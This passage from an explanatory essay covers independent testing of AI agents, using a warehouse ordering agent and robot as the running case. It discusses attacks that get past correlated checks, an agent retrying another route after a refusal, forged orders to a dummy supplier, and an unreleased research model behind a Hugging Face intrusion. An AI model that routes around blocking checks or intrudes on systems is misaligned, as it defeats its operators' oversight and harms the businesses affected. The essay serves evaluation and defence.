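0.9 × 0.02³ + 0.1 × 0.82³ ≈ 5.5%

That is 55 times the figure a vendor would get by multiplying the averages. Any two checks would both miss about 68 of every 1,000 attacks, so the evaluator would easily notice the difference from the 10 expected from multiplying their averages. An attacker who learned to write only the difficult kind of attack would succeed 55% of the time.

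Recorded verdicts don't show how the agent reacts to a refusal. It may try another route, and the second attempt may get past a check that stopped the first. So the evaluator should also run a sample of attacks with the checks blocking normally. Three checks have eight on-and-off combinations, and comparing the results shows what each check contributes. A good backup check can look useless when it is switched off while the others stay on, so the evaluator also needs runs with only that check on.

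The same runs can show that one control has been credited with blocking attacks that another control stopped. If the forged orders fail just as often without the vendor's monitor, and the monitor alone stops none of them, the warehouse has been relying on the supplier's own order limit. Every run with a control off needs a separate barrier around the whole test. For example, the evaluator can disable the agent's plan check to see whether the scanner stops the robot for the dummy, but should keep people out of the aisle.

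### What makes an evaluator independent?

A vendor that chooses the evaluator, the tests and the wording of the result can make almost any failure look like a pass. An evaluator's independence therefore depends on who pays, who chooses the tests, what the evaluator can see and what it may publish.

Under the criteria in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Financial independence is difficult when that company pays for the evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, although Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, according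 to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture also makes money by helping businesses deploy AI, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with AI developers. An article in Tech Policy Press proposes that leading AI companies pay into a common fund for assessments, which would make it harder for any one of them to punish an evaluator for a bad result.

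An evaluator with secure funding can still run tests written by the vendor. At a workshop described by Stanford HAI, Rumman Chowdhury, head of Humane Intelligence, criticised the standard practice where "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves". The warehouse could let the vendor object to a test as unrealistic, but only in writing, and the evaluator would publish the objection with the result.

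Access determines which faults an evaluator can find. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), the AI safety research group Apollo Research argues that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. The same is true of a deployment. An evaluator who gets only a login to the warehouse agent can't tell whether the policy engine has a gap or whether anyone answers an alarm at night.

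Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

Two developers brought outside evaluators into their offices in autumn 2026. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. OpenAI followed on 16 November, naming four assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The terms of three of these arrangements differ considerably.

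| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Employee-like, with company equipment and internal tools | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | A handful of models, selected evaluations and past transcripts |
| What the company can keep out of a report | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information and all results on internal-only models |
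| What the evaluator can disclose about this | That Anthropic redacted material, and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affected the conclusions | Whether restrictions affected the conclusions, and which access requests OpenAI declined |

A developer's power to redact can limit what readers can verify. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. Readers know that evidence is missing and which conclusions rest on it, but they have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

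A month before the arrangement was announced, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it could not work because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can end the access whenever it likes. METR itself disclosed the ties, and its openness about the redactions suggests that it is willing to displease Anthropic. But this doesn't answer the last objection, because nothing in the published arrangement gives METR authority comparable to that of a bank supervisor, whom the bank can't dismiss.

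OpenAI's programme drew a different complaint, about how much access assessors get. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had also promised "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce's access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx pointed out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. Apollo is one of the two, but even its assessors have to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

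Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, according to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of Altman's promise. He compares Goodfire's role to contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

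Transluce's terms have some strengths. OpenAI covers its computing and office costs but pays it nothing else, and Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But the terms also ban Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit. An unreleased research model was behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion, and under these terms Transluce could not have told the public what it found about that model.

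METR has the widest access of the three, while Transluce's agreement gives the clearest route for a dispute. All three assess developers, so METR's report won't show whether the warehouse's credentials can order forty motors, and Transluce won't inspect aisle 7. A customer can learn from them how well a developer tests its models, but has to arrange its own evaluation of the system it built with those models.

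### What a certificate attests

Most buyers will see a certificate long before they meet an evaluator. The common kinds attest different things.

| Assessment | What it attests | Who assesses | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 report | A service provider's general controls, such as access and availability | An accounting firm | The provider |
| ISO 42001 certificate | A company has a working system for managing its AI | A certification body | The certified company |
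| AIUC-1 certificate | A particular agent met a set of controls and went through technical tests | AIUC and an accredited auditor | The agent's vendor |
| Halos inspection | A product's design and documents meet requirements for use with NVIDIA's safety parts | NVIDIA's inspection lab | NVIDIA runs the lab for its partners |
| Bug bounty | Someone found a particular flaw | Any researcher who takes part | The company that owns the product, usually for each flaw |

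An ISO 42001 audit has two stages, according to Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*. The auditors first review the documents and the design of the management system, then check how it operates. The certificate lasts three years, with an audit each year. Certification could show that the warehouse regularly reviews the risks of its agents, but a well-managed company can still deploy an agent with a dangerous tool.

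AIUC-1, a certification launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), examines the agent more directly. According to Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, it has more than 50 controls, including some for prompt injection and unauthorised actions. Sensiba, a firm that offers AIUC-1 audits, describes a review of production code, configuration and logs, followed by tests with thousands of hostile prompts. A buyer should ask how many different scenarios those prompts represent and whether the attackers could adapt.

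The main weakness is that AIUC has so many roles in certification. Zeltser says it writes the framework, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that pass. Its staff also help vendors close the gaps they find before certification, in a process that usually takes four to eight weeks, according to the Cloud Security Alliance. The vendor chooses which agent to certify and which auditor reviews the evidence. Zeltser compares this with credit-rating agencies, which earned their income from the companies they rated and contributed to the 2008 financial crisis by inflating ratings.

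AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if the agents they insure cause damage. That is a real incentive that rating agencies didn't have. But it applies only to losses the policies cover, and an insurer can also protect itself by charging more or excluding a risk, neither of which makes the agent safer.

In October 2026, the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), which governs SOC 2, joined AIUC in offering an assurance certification for AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). The certification combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). The partnership brings in an established professional body, but AIUC's several roles will remain a concern unless the partners separate them.

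For the robot, a vendor might show a certificate from NVIDIA's Halos inspection lab. NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* describes the lab's work as "independent inspection", but the *Certificate of Accreditation* (2025) from ANAB, the US body that accredited the lab, classifies it as a "Type C (second party) body". A Type C body can belong to a company that makes or supplies what it inspects. Under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies, third-party inspectors have to meet the stricter Type A requirements, which are part of the assessment checklist used by the Indian accreditor NABCB (2026).

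The accreditation still has some value because, according to ANSI's *ANAB Accredits NVIDIA Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab* (2026), it independently verifies that the lab works competently, consistently and impartially. However, the outside check covers the lab, while the robot has been checked by NVIDIA's own lab. In the scope that ANAB published in June 2025, every inspection is only a review of documentation, much of it against NVIDIA's own safety manuals. The lab's accreditation certificate expires on 2 January 2027, so a buyer should ask for the current certificate and its scope.

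Bug bounties reverse the usual incentive by paying researchers to find failures. They suit the first of the six claims well. The warehouse's vendor could offer $10,000 to anyone who gets an order to a dummy supplier without a decision by the policy engine. If nobody claims the reward, the control may be strong, or skilled researchers may have found better-paid work. The vendor also can't safely invite strangers to experiment with a robot in a working warehouse.

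A vendor could hold all of these certificates even if no one has ever isolated the agent while the robot was moving. For example, the AIUC-1 scope might end at the dispatch request and the Halos inspection might begin at the robot's controller, so neither would cover the connection between them. The buyer should ask each assessor to mark the parts they examined on one shared diagram, then have someone test any unmarked connections.

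### Cost, secrecy and frequent updates

Vendors and deployers can object that an evaluation like this costs too much for an agent that orders $180 belts. The sandbox runs are fairly cheap. Running each of the 1,200 attacks twice, and each of the 1,500 ordinary reports once with controls on and once with them off, takes 5,400 runs. If each run takes three minutes, ten copies of the system would finish in 27 hours. The attackers cost much more. Their 400 hours at $150 an hour come to $60,000 before any bonuses.

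If 100 customers use the same platform, the vendor can commission that work once, at $600 per customer, and each customer can test only its own tools, limits and robots. This works only if the customers use the same version and settings, because an attack team's failure against a closed network is little evidence that a customer who has opened the network is safe. A small warehouse can also avoid most of the evaluation by restricting its agent to drafting orders, with no access to robots.

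Vendors can reasonably object that independent evaluation creates security risks. A published attack can help criminals, and an evaluator with deep access can leak a customer's data or become a target for thieves. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, has mapped levels of outside access to AI systems against their security risks, in a project supported by Google. To reduce these risks, an evaluator can work on the vendor's premises and keep the text of successful attacks private until the vendor has fixed the flaw. These precautions don't require hiding the versions tested, the settings, the pass levels or the number of failures. If a vendor won't share even those details with a buyer under a confidentiality agreement, the buyer has to rely on the vendor's word.

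Frequent updates are the hardest problem. As fathomai points out in *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, a system that passed last month may behave differently today. AIUC retests agents every three months, but if the vendor changes the model every month, two out of three versions will not be tested. A certificate should therefore name the versions it covers and lapse when one of them changes materially.

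After each minor update, the warehouse can run a smaller set of 300 new attacks, which takes ten copies of the system an hour and a half. If a security patch is needed sooner, the warehouse can install it immediately and require the supervisor's approval for every order until the results are in.
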